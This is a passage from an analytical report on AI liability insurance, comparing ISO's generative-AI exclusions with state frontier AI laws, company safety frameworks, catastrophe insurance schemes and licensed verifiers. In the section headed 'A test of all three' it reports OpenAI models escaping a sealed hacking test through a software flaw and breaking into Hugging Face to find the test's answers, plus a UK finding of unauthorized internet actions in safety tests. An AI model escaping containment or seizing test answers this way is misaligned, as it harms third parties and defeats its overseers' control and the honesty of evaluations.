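AIUC's procedure makes the effect on safety hard to measure. As Limebear and Schellman describe it, the technical tests begin only after the company has fixed the gaps, so there is no earlier score to compare with. AIUC could run the same tests at the start and at the end and publish both results. It could also test some agents whose owners had applied but were still waiting for certification, to see how much they would have improved anyway.

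## How do policy forms compare with law and with AI companies' own safety rules?

ISO's exclusions affect a roofer who uses a chatbot, and AIUC's certificate affects a supplier that sells an AI agent. Neither has much effect on the companies that build the underlying models, which are governed mainly by a few new statutes and by safety rules they write themselves.

### What the state laws require

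California acted first with SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full. The law covers developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, which limits them to a handful of companies.

Such a developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it tests for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies and how it protects its models from theft. It must also publish a report with each new model. If it discovers a "critical safety incident", it has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. Only the attorney general can sue over violations, for at most $1 million each.

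The law targets catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or a model escaping control. Harm such as a roofing company's chatbot defaming a competitor falls far below this threshold.

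The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the program and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, can write further rules. The department also regulates New York's insurers, so the same superintendent will oversee AI developers' safety disclosures and insurers' AI exclusions, though the Act doesn't connect the two jobs.

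Illinois's governor signed a third law on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027 and has the same 72-hour deadline and penalties as New York's. From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on what it finds.

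Illinois's statute requires audits and sets standards for auditors' independence, and New York's does not require audits. CSIS is mistaken in saying that New York requires them and that Illinois sets no such standards. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York has an equivalent of Illinois's audit.

Lawmakers weakened some of these rules before they took effect. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 required annual audits from 2030, but the final law does not. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million and delayed enforcement until January 2027. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is less than one day's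 revenue.

SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so an injured person can still sue a developer for negligence, and the penalty does not cap what the developer might owe its victims. Schwarcz and Wolff's description of the law could give the impression that it does. But none of the three statutes gives an injured person a new right to compensation.

### Rules the companies write themselves

The state laws build on safety policies that the largest developers already had. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework the same year, and Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. All three use the same basic method, in which the company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur produce a biological weapon, then tests for them and adds safeguards if a model gets too close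 to having them.

These rules have sometimes delayed a release. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model that anyone could download and modify, to run more safety tests. It then trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The copy stayed below the framework's "high" threshold, and OpenAI released the model a few weeks later than planned.

CSIS reports that in April 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to vetted users because it considered the model's ability to find software flaws too dangerous for general release. CSIS presents this as the company's own judgment, and no state law would have required it. Restricting access also made the model harder to insure against. A June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, found that insurers could not examine restricted models well enough to judge the danger they posed.

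Companies can also drop their commitments. OpenAI's original framework tracked four dangers, including persuasion, and OpenAI promised not to release a model whose risk in any of them remained above "medium" after safeguards. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the list and chose to address it through other policies. The revised framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly announces the change.

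The state laws make such promises more binding, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. But the company still decides what to promise, and it can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that commits to a specific test therefore takes on a legal risk that a rival with vaguer commitments avoids. A New York bill, listed in LegiList's *S 10456* (2026), would have the state set minimum standards for the frameworks, but it was still in committee in May.

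The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. This may be partly because the law mostly requires them to continue what they were doing and have someone check it.

### Europe's wider and slower law

The European Union's AI Act also applies to businesses that use AI for certain sensitive purposes. An employer that screens job applicants with AI, for example, will have duties of its own. The Act's maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

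According to CSIS, the Act's bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025, its rules for general-purpose models in August 2025 and its transparency rules in August 2026. But the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, six days before they were due to start. They now begin on December 2, 2027, for standalone systems, such as hiring software, and on August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

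The EU had planned a second law to help people harmed by AI sue for compensation, but the European Commission formally withdrew it in July 2025. CSIS concludes that private contracts now decide who pays in Europe, as they do in the United States.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. A European shopper hurt by a falling canopy could therefore sue the maker of a defective estimating tool without proving negligence. The law professor Andrea Bertolini, quoted by CSIS, expects the directive to remain largely ineffective because it keeps the limitations that led to few successful claims under the old version. Even so, it gives injured people a claim against software companies that most American states don't clearly provide.

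### How the three compare

The table compares ISO's exclusions with the American state laws and the companies' frameworks.

| | ISO's AI exclusions | State frontier AI laws | Companies' frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Any business whose insurer attaches the form | Developers of the largest models, mainly those with over $500 million in revenue | The company that wrote the framework |
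| What they require | Nothing; they remove cover | A published framework, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits | Tests, and safeguards above set thresholds |
| Speed | Six months from publication to availability, then up to a year to reach every renewal | For SB 53, about a year from first draft to taking effect | As fast as the company chooses |
| Information | None until someone makes a claim | Public frameworks and model reports; confidential incident reports | Whatever test results the company publishes |
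| Penalty | The business pays for its own losses | Up to $1 million or $3 million per violation | None, except under the state laws |
| Reversal | The insurer drops the form, or the customer changes insurer | The legislature votes again | The company publishes a new version |
| Outsiders harmed by AI | May find nobody able to pay | Keep their existing right to sue | Benefit only if the safeguards work |

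Insurance has less of a speed advantage than CSIS suggests. California's legislature passed SB 53 in under nine months, and the law took effect before most businesses could have received an ISO exclusion. Europe has been much slower. Governments can also act without a new statute, as the Trump administration did when it used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

A large developer can easily afford the fine for breaking state law, while a contractor whose insurance excludes AI could lose its business over one injury. But the contractor faces that loss only if somebody is hurt and sues, whereas the attorney general can fine a developer for a missing report even if nobody is harmed.

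The biggest difference is that the laws and the frameworks describe conduct, such as testing a model before release, while ISO's exclusions describe losses, so a business can't do anything to satisfy them except avoid generative AI. The exclusions also apply to different companies than the laws and frameworks do, so neither is a good substitute for the other. Removing every ISO exclusion, for example, would not make Anthropic or OpenAI test a model.

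Many companies fall between the two groups. The supplier of the contractor's estimating tool probably built it on someone else's model, so the frontier laws don't cover the supplier. The supplier's general liability policy may include ISO's exclusion, but a claim over a wrong estimate may belong under professional liability. The strictest rules the supplier has to follow are probably in its customers' contracts, which may require certification.

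### A test of all three

An accident in July 2026 showed how much falls outside policy forms, law and AI companies' own safety rules. According to CSIS, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sealed environment with their safety guardrails switched off. The models exploited a flaw in the software containing them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in search of the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models had done it.

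OpenAI may not have had to report the incident under SB 53, which was already in force. Nobody was hurt, which rules out most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident. The remaining one covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether exploiting a software flaw is deceptive and whether a hacking test is designed to elicit an escape.

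ISO's exclusions were also irrelevant, because general liability policies don't treat data as tangible property and Hugging Face's own losses would be a matter for its cyber insurer. OpenAI's containment rules had already failed, so Hugging Face had to seek redress itself from OpenAI, with which it had no contract. It asked for a full log of what the models did and $100 million worth of computing power to defend the wider AI community. OpenAI had not agreed to this when CSIS wrote its report.

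Such escapes may not be rare. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs.

### How developers cover their own losses

ISO's exclusions matter little to the largest developers, which already carry most of their own risk. OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million is a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that reportedly arranged OpenAI's cover, says insurers are not yet willing to put enough money at risk to cover these companies. By contrast, CSIS notes that one large company can buy billions of dollars of cover for older risks such as fire.

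OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered a captive, an insurance company that a business creates and owns to insure itself. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber risks and other liabilities since the 2010s.

Suppose a developer puts $1 billion into a captive and then loses an $800 million lawsuit. The captive pays, and the group is $800 million poorer, just as it would have been without one. A captive does set money aside for claims, and it lets the developer pass part of the risk to reinsurers, who may ask hard questions before accepting it. But if the captive keeps the whole risk, no outsider has a reason to check how safe the models are.

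A rich developer that carries its own risk can pay for ordinary accidents, so it should still have a reason to prevent them. The best argument for requiring developers to buy insurance therefore concerns catastrophes that would cost more than the company owns.

### When many customers use the same model

A shared model could cause many smaller losses at once, which is a problem even if each loss is easy to insure separately. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance each year that its AI will cause a $100,000 loss.

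If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $10 million. The number of claims will vary by chance, but it should almost never exceed 130. The insurer can charge each business $1,000, plus something for expenses, and needs a few million dollars in reserve.

Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and the 1 percent is the chance that a fault in it harms all of them in the same year. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other. It would take a century to collect that much in premiums. Reinsurance would not help much if the reinsurer's other clients insured users of the same model.

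Real faults should fall between these extremes. A flaw that harmed only one customer in 20 would produce 500 claims costing $50 million, a terrible year for an insurer but one it could prepare for. The insurer could also limit its losses by spreading its customers across models. If half the customers used a different model, the worst single fault would cost $500 million instead of $1 billion. The insurer would have to ask customers which models they use, and ISO's exclusions don't require anyone to ask.

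Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, expect failures caused by a model's limited abilities to become rarer as AI improves, but warn that these failures may become more correlated if only a few developers supply everyone. An insurer could then have fewer claims in most years but larger losses in its worst year.

A single fault can harm many businesses at once, and this danger is not unique to AI. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. An exclusion protects the insurer from such an event but does not make it less likely, and thousands of businesses would face claims at the same time without insurance.

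### Requiring developers to insure

Trout proposes a law requiring a few major AI developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. It would leave everyday losses to the market. A captive insurer that kept all the risk within the developer's corporate group would not meet the requirement.

Ideally, AI developers would jointly own one specialist mutual insurer that covers them all. A disaster at one company could turn the public against all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident turned it against nuclear power, so each has a reason to want the others to be careful. Each may also neglect safety research because its benefits spread to competitors, and a mutual could pay for that research for all of them.

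The proposal has drawbacks. A mutual's inspectors would need access to its members' most valuable secrets. A new developer would also have to buy its compulsory insurance from a company owned by its competitors, who might delay admitting it. Trout, who considers the objection that nobody can price such risks, works for an insurer that hopes to price them.

Nuclear power offers a possible model for covering accidents too large for one insurer. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American plant operator buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which the federal government backs. According to CSIS, AIUC's July report sketches an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

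Suppose that fund is $20 billion and five developers share it equally. A $15 billion disaster would use up the private cover, each developer would pay $2.9 billion toward the rest, and the government would pay nothing. A $50 billion disaster would cost each developer $4 billion and leave the government to pay $29.5 billion.

The large shares would give developers a strong reason to watch each other. But the American nuclear industry spreads its contributions over more than 90 reactors, while five AI companies would have to find billions of dollars just when a disaster had frightened their investors.

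CSIS wants Congress to prepare this kind of scheme but wait for better data on losses before putting it in place. It argues that the federal layer would cost nothing if private insurance develops well, because it would never trigger. That overlooks the value of the promise to developers and their investors, who could take more risk from the first day if they knew the government would pay for the worst outcomes.

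It would also be hard to define when the scheme applies. A nuclear accident happens at a known place and time, but a flawed model could cause thousands of separate losses in different industries over several months.

Price-Anderson also limits what operators can owe. Weil, a law professor, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that this makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent disasters, because a cap weakens operators' incentive to avoid the largest ones. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for near misses, so that a developer pays for the catastrophe it risked as well as the smaller harm it caused.

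The method depends on how often near misses occur. Suppose a court can't realistically collect more than $500 million in one case. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the awards could add up to the cost of a $500 billion catastrophe. With only 10, they could add up to just $5 billion. Weil accepts that the method would fail if near misses were rare, and courts would have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened.

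Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, raises a more basic objection to government support. Public funds compensate people injured by vaccines partly because vaccination protects everyone, but it is less clear why taxpayers should bear the risks of a private technology that may not produce such a public benefit.

### Licensed verifiers

Connecticut is trying a different way to address outsiders' inability to see how safe an AI system is. A law signed in June 2026 lets the state license up to five private organizations to check AI systems in a pilot starting July 1, 2027. CSIS explains that the state will decide which harms a system should avoid, and the verifiers will work out how to test for them. Companies can choose whether to take part, and if they do, courts can consider the verification as evidence in a lawsuit.

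If the supplier of the contractor's estimating tool had its product verified before the canopy fell, it could use the result in a Connecticut lawsuit to show that it had been careful. The injured shopper could try to show otherwise.

A bill in Ohio, which was still in committee in August, would go much further. It would presume the supplier not liable for any harm the verification covered. The shopper could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the supplier had committed intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or hidden a serious risk it discovered later. If the verifier had simply missed the fault, the shopper would probably get nothing from the supplier. The supplier's insurance would become cheaper mainly because victims would be less able to claim.

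CSIS strongly supports licensed verifiers. The nonprofit organization Fathom devised the idea and also paid for CSIS's report, which discloses the funding.

Weil has objected that AI companies would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose and paid the agencies that gave high ratings to risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that a license and limits on financial ties would prevent this, whereas nobody supervised the rating agencies. But the Securities and Exchange Commission had recognized the leading agencies since 1975, and issuers wanted favorable ratings partly because many financial rules relied on them. The verification laws would give AI companies a similar motive. Illinois's rule that an auditor's fee can't depend on the result helps, but a client can still hire a different auditor the next year.

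A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would require licensed verifiers to check the largest developers every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. For three years, it would also block state laws that regulate the development of AI models. This could affect the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, although it isn't clear where the draft separates developing a model from using one.

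### How law and insurance affect each other

Companies buy liability insurance because the law can make them pay for harm. Weil and colleagues use self-driving cars as an example. A human driver is usually liable for a crash and so needs insurance. Once the car drives itself, more of the liability should fall on the manufacturer, and demand for insurance will shift toward manufacturers too.

Under current law, AI developers often have relatively little liability to insure against. Weil argues that a developer that runs the customary safety tests is unlikely to be negligent, even if it knows the tests aren't good enough. Weil would hold developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, as the law does people who use dynamite or keep tigers, so that they would pay for the harm however careful they had been. If courts or legislatures agreed, developers would want far more than the few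 hundred million dollars of cover that insurers now seem willing to sell.

Insurance can also give legislators a reason to do less. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this happened with cybersecurity. For about two decades, officials assumed that insurers would collect data on attacks, and Congress did not order critical industries to report them until 2022. They think mandatory reporting could have started 20 years earlier and would have led to a better insurance market. Other obstacles, such as companies' reluctance to disclose attacks, probably contributed to the delay.

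Insurers sometimes lobby for stricter safety rules, which reduce their claims, and Trout counts this lobbying among the ways insurers can prevent harm. But an insurer that excludes AI losses saves nothing when AI becomes safer, so it has little reason to lobby for them.

Schwarcz and Wolff praise SB 53 because its reports could supply some of the missing data, but insurers will not get much from them at first. All three states keep incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymous annual totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The reports also leave out routine failures, such as false advertisements and bad estimates, which cause the losses a general liability insurer needs to price. Illinois's published audits may be more useful to an insurer deciding whether to cover a developer.

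### China tells its insurers to cover AI

China's government has taken a more direct approach. On March 2, 2026, four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, naming AI as a priority sector. CSIS says the guidelines call for special insurance products and a national system of reserves to support them, starting in three regions, including those around Beijing and Shanghai.

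PICC, a state-controlled insurer and China's largest for property and casualty risks, already sells a trial policy for generative AI. It covers claims that AI-made content infringes intellectual property, misuses somebody's image or damages a reputation. The reputation cover is similar to what CG 40 48 removes from the American roofer's policy.

CSIS says Chinese companies don't face the shortage of cover that it fears in the United States. The evidence for this is thin. Premiums for technology insurance grew by about 44 percent in 2025, compared with 7.4 percent for the whole industry, but that growth came before the guidelines, and the premiums covered many technologies besides AI. The figures also don't show whether a small contractor in China can buy a policy for its chatbot.

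China may be able to expand cover more easily because the state controls its main insurers and they face fewer lawsuits than American insurers do. According to CSIS, the guidelines are meant to speed up the use of new technology. If insurers respond by covering AI without asking how customers use it, they will recreate the moral hazard of silent cover. Official instructions may also fail to produce insurance, as when about half the factories ignored the Shenzhen pollution rule.

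## Who holds the drafters to account, and whose interests shape the wording?

ISO wrote the American AI exclusions, state regulators accepted them, and each insurer chose whether to use them. No American official told insurers to exclude AI, so a roofer who loses cover this way has no obvious person to complain to. In China, by contrast, the government told insurers to cover AI.

CSIS calls insurance "The Regulator No One Elected" and admits some discomfort about leaving public safety to companies that need only consider their own losses. It defends the arrangement by arguing that federal laws have often been politically impossible, or out of date by the time they passed. The label is a little unfair, because California and ten other states elect their insurance commissioners, whose staff review policy forms.

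### What a commissioner can reject

A state insurance commissioner who dislikes an exclusion needs a legal reason to reject it. New York's superintendent can disapprove a liability form that is misleading or violates public policy. Texas has similar grounds for disapproval, and also lists unjust or deceptive wording. Florida's grounds include exceptions that "deceptively affect the risk" a policy appears to cover.

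These tests mostly concern whether a customer might be misled. ISO's exclusion is a separate page with generative AI in its title, so it passes easily. CSIS notes that commissioners supervise insurers' finances and protect consumers, but generally don't tell insurers which risks to take. Commissioners have little reason to ask whether the roofer will check the chatbot's work, or who will compensate the rival it defames.

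"Public policy" is broad enough to support a tougher review, and some large states have resisted an ISO exclusion before. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, ISO asked the states to accept terrorism exclusions. By late February 2002, 45 states had agreed, but California, Florida, Georgia, New York and Texas, with more than a third of the country's population, had not. That November, Congress overrode the exclusions already in policies, required insurers to offer terrorism cover and agreed to share the losses.

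Regulators have shown much less resistance to the AI exclusions. A presenter from Insuraviews, quoted by Big "I", said regulators usually disapprove new kinds of exclusion far more often, and thought they saw the AI exclusions as "a standard risk management tool rather than a restriction of coverage". The presenters gave four reasons for the few rejections, such as excessive breadth, but did not say which states had rejected which forms, so their summary doesn't show whether New York turned down a form that Florida accepted.

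The states identified so far, including Florida, are those that approved the most requests. Florida may be on the list partly because it lets insurers use most commercial forms without approval if they submit them 30 days ahead with a notarized statement that the forms comply with state law.

Regulators also have many forms to review. Insuraviews examined more than 40,000 forms of all kinds that insurers filed between January 1 and April 21, 2026. If those were spread evenly, each state would have received nearly 800, or about ten every working day. An examiner is unlikely to spend much time on a one-page exclusion in familiar ISO wording.

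### Reading the words against the insurer

Courts see an exclusion only after something has gone wrong, but they can do more about it than a regulator can. If an exclusion has two reasonable meanings, judges in most states choose the one that covers the customer, because the insurer supplied the words and the customer usually couldn't negotiate them.

A court might find two readings of ISO's definition reasonable, one that counts the factory camera's "pass" or "fail" as a "response" and one that doesn't. The factory should then win. The rule doesn't help the roofer whose chatbot invented a safety violation, because nobody could reasonably say that a chatbot isn't generative AI.

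The rule also penalizes the wrong party, in a sense, because the insurer that adopted ISO's sentence pays the claim, while ISO loses nothing unless its customers complain. Complaints may lead to clearer wording that covers less. After years of lawsuits over the exception for "sudden and accidental" pollution, the replacement exclusion dropped that exception.

PYMNTS reports a warning from the legal blog Policyholder Pulse that AI exclusions could make some companies' cover illusory. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an exclusion that removes all the cover a policy promises. That argument might help a company whose only product is a chatbot, but not a roofer, whose policy still covers accidents such as a ladder falling on a passer-by.

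### Holding insurers to what they told regulators

New Jersey's Supreme Court found another way to police exclusions in *Morton International v. General Accident* (1993). For decades, the owners of a plant in northern New Jersey had let mercury run into a creek. The state pursued Morton, which had taken over the business, for the cleanup. Morton claimed under its old liability policies, which contained the 1970 pollution exclusion. The court agreed with the insurers that "sudden" in the exclusion meant abrupt, which would normally have defeated Morton's claim.

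But the court also examined what the insurers' rating bureaus had told state regulators in 1970. The bureaus had said that most policies already left pollution uncovered, because polluters usually expected the damage, and that the exclusion merely clarified this. In fact, the exclusion removed cover for gradual pollution that nobody had expected or intended, and insurers had not cut their prices in return.

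The court therefore held the insurers to their own explanation and would apply the exclusion only to companies that had intentionally released a known pollutant. Morton still lost, because its predecessors had knowingly discharged waste for years. Most courts elsewhere that considered this argument, called regulatory estoppel, rejected it, often because they thought a clear exclusion meant the same thing whatever anyone had told the regulator.

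*Morton* could matter for AI in New Jersey. PropertyCasualty360's commentary describes ISO's new exclusions as clarifying what the program always intended, while Verisk's Lam told Insurance Journal that AI creates exposures "that were never contemplated before". Suppose an insurer told New Jersey's regulators that its policies had never covered AI losses, so the exclusion took nothing away. A roofer with one of those policies could argue that it had covered defamation whether a person or an AI wrote the advertisement, and that the insurer can't remove that cover by calling the change a clarification.

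An insurer can avoid the problem by admitting that the form reduces cover. AIG came closer to doing so in Illinois when, according to CSIS, it told regulators that claims over generative AI would "likely increase over time". The *Morton* rule encourages such candor, but it works only if somebody keeps the insurer's explanation and a customer's lawyer later finds it.

### Antitrust law and the fight over ISO's 1986 form

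The McCarran-Ferguson Act gives insurers more freedom than most businesses to agree on what they won't cover. Roofers who agreed on which guarantees they would all refuse to give would risk a federal antitrust suit. Congress passed the act in 1945, a year after the Supreme Court ruled that federal antitrust law applied to insurance.

The Act leaves insurance regulation to the states, and the NAIC still relies on it when opposing federal laws that would override state rules on insurers' own use of AI. The Act also exempts the business of insurance from federal antitrust law to the extent that state law regulates it, but this exemption does not cover boycotts, coercion or intimidation.

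ISO's general liability form produced the leading case on that exception, *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993). Nineteen states and many private plaintiffs sued a group of insurers, reinsurers, brokers and ISO itself. They alleged that Hartford and three other large insurers had disliked the forms ISO drafted in 1984 and wanted four changes:

- a policy that paid only for claims made during the policy year
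- a "retroactive date", so that the insurer would not pay for harm before that date
- no cover for pollution, even if it was sudden and accidental
- legal costs that counted toward the policy limit

According to the complaints, Hartford and Allstate could not get what they wanted through ISO's committees at first, so they recruited reinsurers in the United States and London. The reinsurers threatened to stop reinsuring American liability policies unless ISO changed the forms. ISO's executive committee then added the retroactive date and removed pollution cover, but rejected the other two demands. Once most states had approved the new forms, ISO stopped supporting its 1973 form, so most of its members could no longer use it in practice.

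The case reached the Supreme Court before any trial, so the justices decided only whether the alleged conduct could break the law. They agreed that the American insurers had not lost their exemption by working with foreign reinsurers.

The justices split five to four over the meaning of "boycott". The majority said reinsurers who jointly refuse to cover a risk except on certain terms are only bargaining over those terms. Their refusal becomes a boycott when they withhold unrelated business to put pressure on the other side. The complaints could be read to allege threats of this kind, so the case continued. A different majority of five let the claims against the London reinsurers proceed.

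The defendants settled in 1994 for about $36 million, much of it for an institute to help local governments manage risk. ISO also agreed to reorganize, which is why insurers gave up control of its board in 1995. Insurers are still its customers, so ISO still has a strong reason to give them wording they want.

The same legal test would apply to AI today. Suppose several reinsurers agree not to reinsure AI losses, and the roofer's insurer adopts the CG 40 48 exclusion as a result. Under *Hartford Fire*, the reinsurers' agreement is probably bargaining over terms, which the exemption protects. If they also refused to reinsure the insurer's fire policies until it added the exclusion to its liability policies, that could be a boycott. A reinsurer acting alone would not be part of a conspiracy.

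There is no sign of such a threat over AI. Insurers have filed similar exclusions, but the Act allows the kind of coordination that comes from sharing a drafter. It would be more worrying if ISO wrote the exclusion into its main general liability form and stopped supporting the version without it, as it did with the 1973 form.

Congress could remove the antitrust exemption, as it did for health insurers in 2021. Small insurers would probably suffer most, because they depend on ISO's shared claims data and would face more legal doubt about using it.

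### Can buyers find other wording?

A customer who dislikes an exclusion can look for an insurer that doesn't use it. Some competition is already visible. Big "I" reports that Insuraviews expects insurers to split AI exclusions into two kinds, blanket ones and ones that restore cover for AI use that the customer discloses and an auditor can check. If that happens, a business with good records could shop for the second kind.

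Firms can also buy standalone AI policies. PYMNTS lists several sellers, including the start-ups Corgi and Embroker, with limits from $2 million to $50 million and premiums starting at a few hundred dollars a year. Those starting premiums are lower than the audits and large contracts described earlier might suggest, but they could still raise the bill by half or more for a firm that pays $650 for its whole liability policy. PYMNTS does not say whether the cheapest policies would pay for a collapsed roof.

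Customers who shop around also need to compare wording, but Schwarcz found that homeowners had little chance to do so before buying. A roofer comparing two quotes sees the prices and limits immediately but may not see the list of attached forms until a policy arrives.

### How hidden are the filings?

Insurers submit most forms through the NAIC's online System for Electronic Rate & Form Filing (SERFF), where anyone can search many states' filings. The consulting firm Milliman downloaded home insurance filings submitted to California, New York and Texas between January 2020 and June 2023 and used machine learning to sort the regulators' objections by topic. Lawyers, former regulators and actuaries checked the results. The same method could show which states objected to AI exclusions and why.

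Few outsiders do this kind of work. Leung and colleagues found that the state-by-state forms behind insurers' own exclusions were not always public, so for those they relied on the trade press, newspapers and analysts' newsletters. Specialists make mistakes too. *The Silent Line* (2026), a briefing on AI and insurance by the law firm McGinnis Lochridge, lists one of ISO's three exclusions as CG 40 35, but Verisk numbers it CG 35 08.

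News of a form can also spread slowly. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion has an edition date of June 2024, according to McGinnis Lochridge, but CSIS credits the Financial Times with first reporting Berkley's regulatory filing in November 2025. Insurers are better informed about each other, and Insuraviews built its service for them, so a public filing system may help insurers copy one another more than it warns their customers.

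ISO owns the copyright in its forms. A lawyer can quote the AI exclusion to criticize it, and trade publications have reprinted the sentences that matter, but a consumer group that posted ISO's whole library would invite a lawsuit. Nobody can own the copyright in a statute. Verisk also marks its annual review for clients as confidential and proprietary on every page, including the pages that list which AI exclusions it plans next. (The review is easy to find online.)

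Some states have fairly demanding rules for policy changes at renewal. New York requires an insurer that plans to add an exclusion to a business customer's policy to write to the customer 60 to 120 days before the policy ends and give a specific reason. If the notice is late, the old terms continue for a time. Timely notice gives a business such as a roofer at least two months to look for another insurer, but it helps only if someone there reads the letter and understands what "personal and advertising injury arising out of generative artificial intelligence" means.

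### Do insurers shape the forms against customers and victims?

Insurers have the most regular access to ISO's drafters, through its advisory panels. Verisk says its September 2025 user conference drew national, regional, mutual and specialty insurers, and reports that 100 percent of them were satisfied. Its staff also attended the annual conference of RIMS, the association for corporate risk managers, so large buyers have some contact with the company. Small buyers such as roofers have almost none, and the same is true of third parties, such as a competitor defamed by a roofer's chatbot.

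Verisk drafts wording that adds cover as well as wording that removes it, so unequal access doesn't prove that ISO writes against customers. For 2026, Verisk planned new farm program options to cover e-bikes and the full cost of replacing machinery, alongside exclusions for AI and other risks. Insurers want both kinds of wording, because extra cover helps them win business. For AI, though, ISO's general liability program has offered them only ways to remove cover.

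The insurers' reply is that exclusions keep basic cover available, as Lam has argued, and affordable.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 contractors, each paying $650 a year, and 300 of them use generative AI. If each user's AI causes an average of $200 in claims a year, the total is $60,000. Spreading that over all the contractors adds $60 to each premium, or about 9 percent, and the 700 who don't use generative AI pay most of it. An exclusion for AI claims spares them the increase, which seems fair to them, but it leaves people harmed by the users' AI with a lower chance of payment.

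The insurer could also ask applicants whether they use AI and charge the 300 users $200 each. Excluding AI is simpler, since the insurer doesn't need to ask or know the right price.

Commissioners could test the reply by asking insurers how much the exclusion lowers their premiums. Insurers would probably answer that they never charged for covering AI, so they have nothing to refund. That may be true, but an exclusion that leaves premiums unchanged resembles the one in *Morton*, where customers paid the same price for less cover.

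### Are commissioners too close to the industry?

Critics of state regulation often point to the "revolving door" between insurers and the agencies that supervise them. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Switching Sides*, this criticism resurfaced when the NAIC wrote its 2023 bulletin on insurers' use of AI. Insurers and consumer groups both lobbied hard, and the bulletin was acceptable to insurers but "a bitter disappointment" to consumer groups.

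The commissioners later proceeded with a new tool for examining insurers' AI systems despite objections from the industry, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. The tool is optional for states, and twelve of them, including California, Florida and Connecticut, tested it from March to September 2026 by requesting documents and trying out interview questions for insurers, as McGinnis Lochridge explains.

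Both episodes concern how insurers use AI, for example to reject claims, so they provide little evidence on whether commissioners are too lenient with AI exclusions. The direct evidence is the tiny disapproval rate, which would fit either a regulator under the industry's influence or a busy one applying a narrow legal test to an optional form that comes with a definition.

Comparing states could show whether industry influence or the legal test better explains commissioners' decisions on AI exclusions. Influence would be the better explanation if commissioners with careers in the industry approved exclusions that others rejected. The legal test would explain the decisions better if states with the same laws made the same ones regardless of who was in office. Inattention may explain as much as either, since the commissioners' main AI project this year was about something else.

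### Who writes the standards that unlock cover?

As insurers begin to attach conditions to AI coverage, the people who write those conditions gain influence. AIUC has the clearest conflict of interest because it sells insurance that requires its own certificate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sets out AIUC's plan for an AI insurance market. It suggests that reinsurers encourage insurers to treat certain standards as a possible minimum for coverage, and that governments recognize effective private standards in guidance or purchasing rules. Either change could bring AIUC a lot of business.

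The plan's 37 authors include four people from AIUC, four from the insurer QBE and three from the broker Aon. They also include Matthew Botvinick of Anthropic, Adrien Ecoffet of OpenAI and Bri Treece of Fathom. Only Trout is responsible for the whole text. The others contributed to or reviewed parts of it, and neither they nor their employers necessarily endorse the rest.

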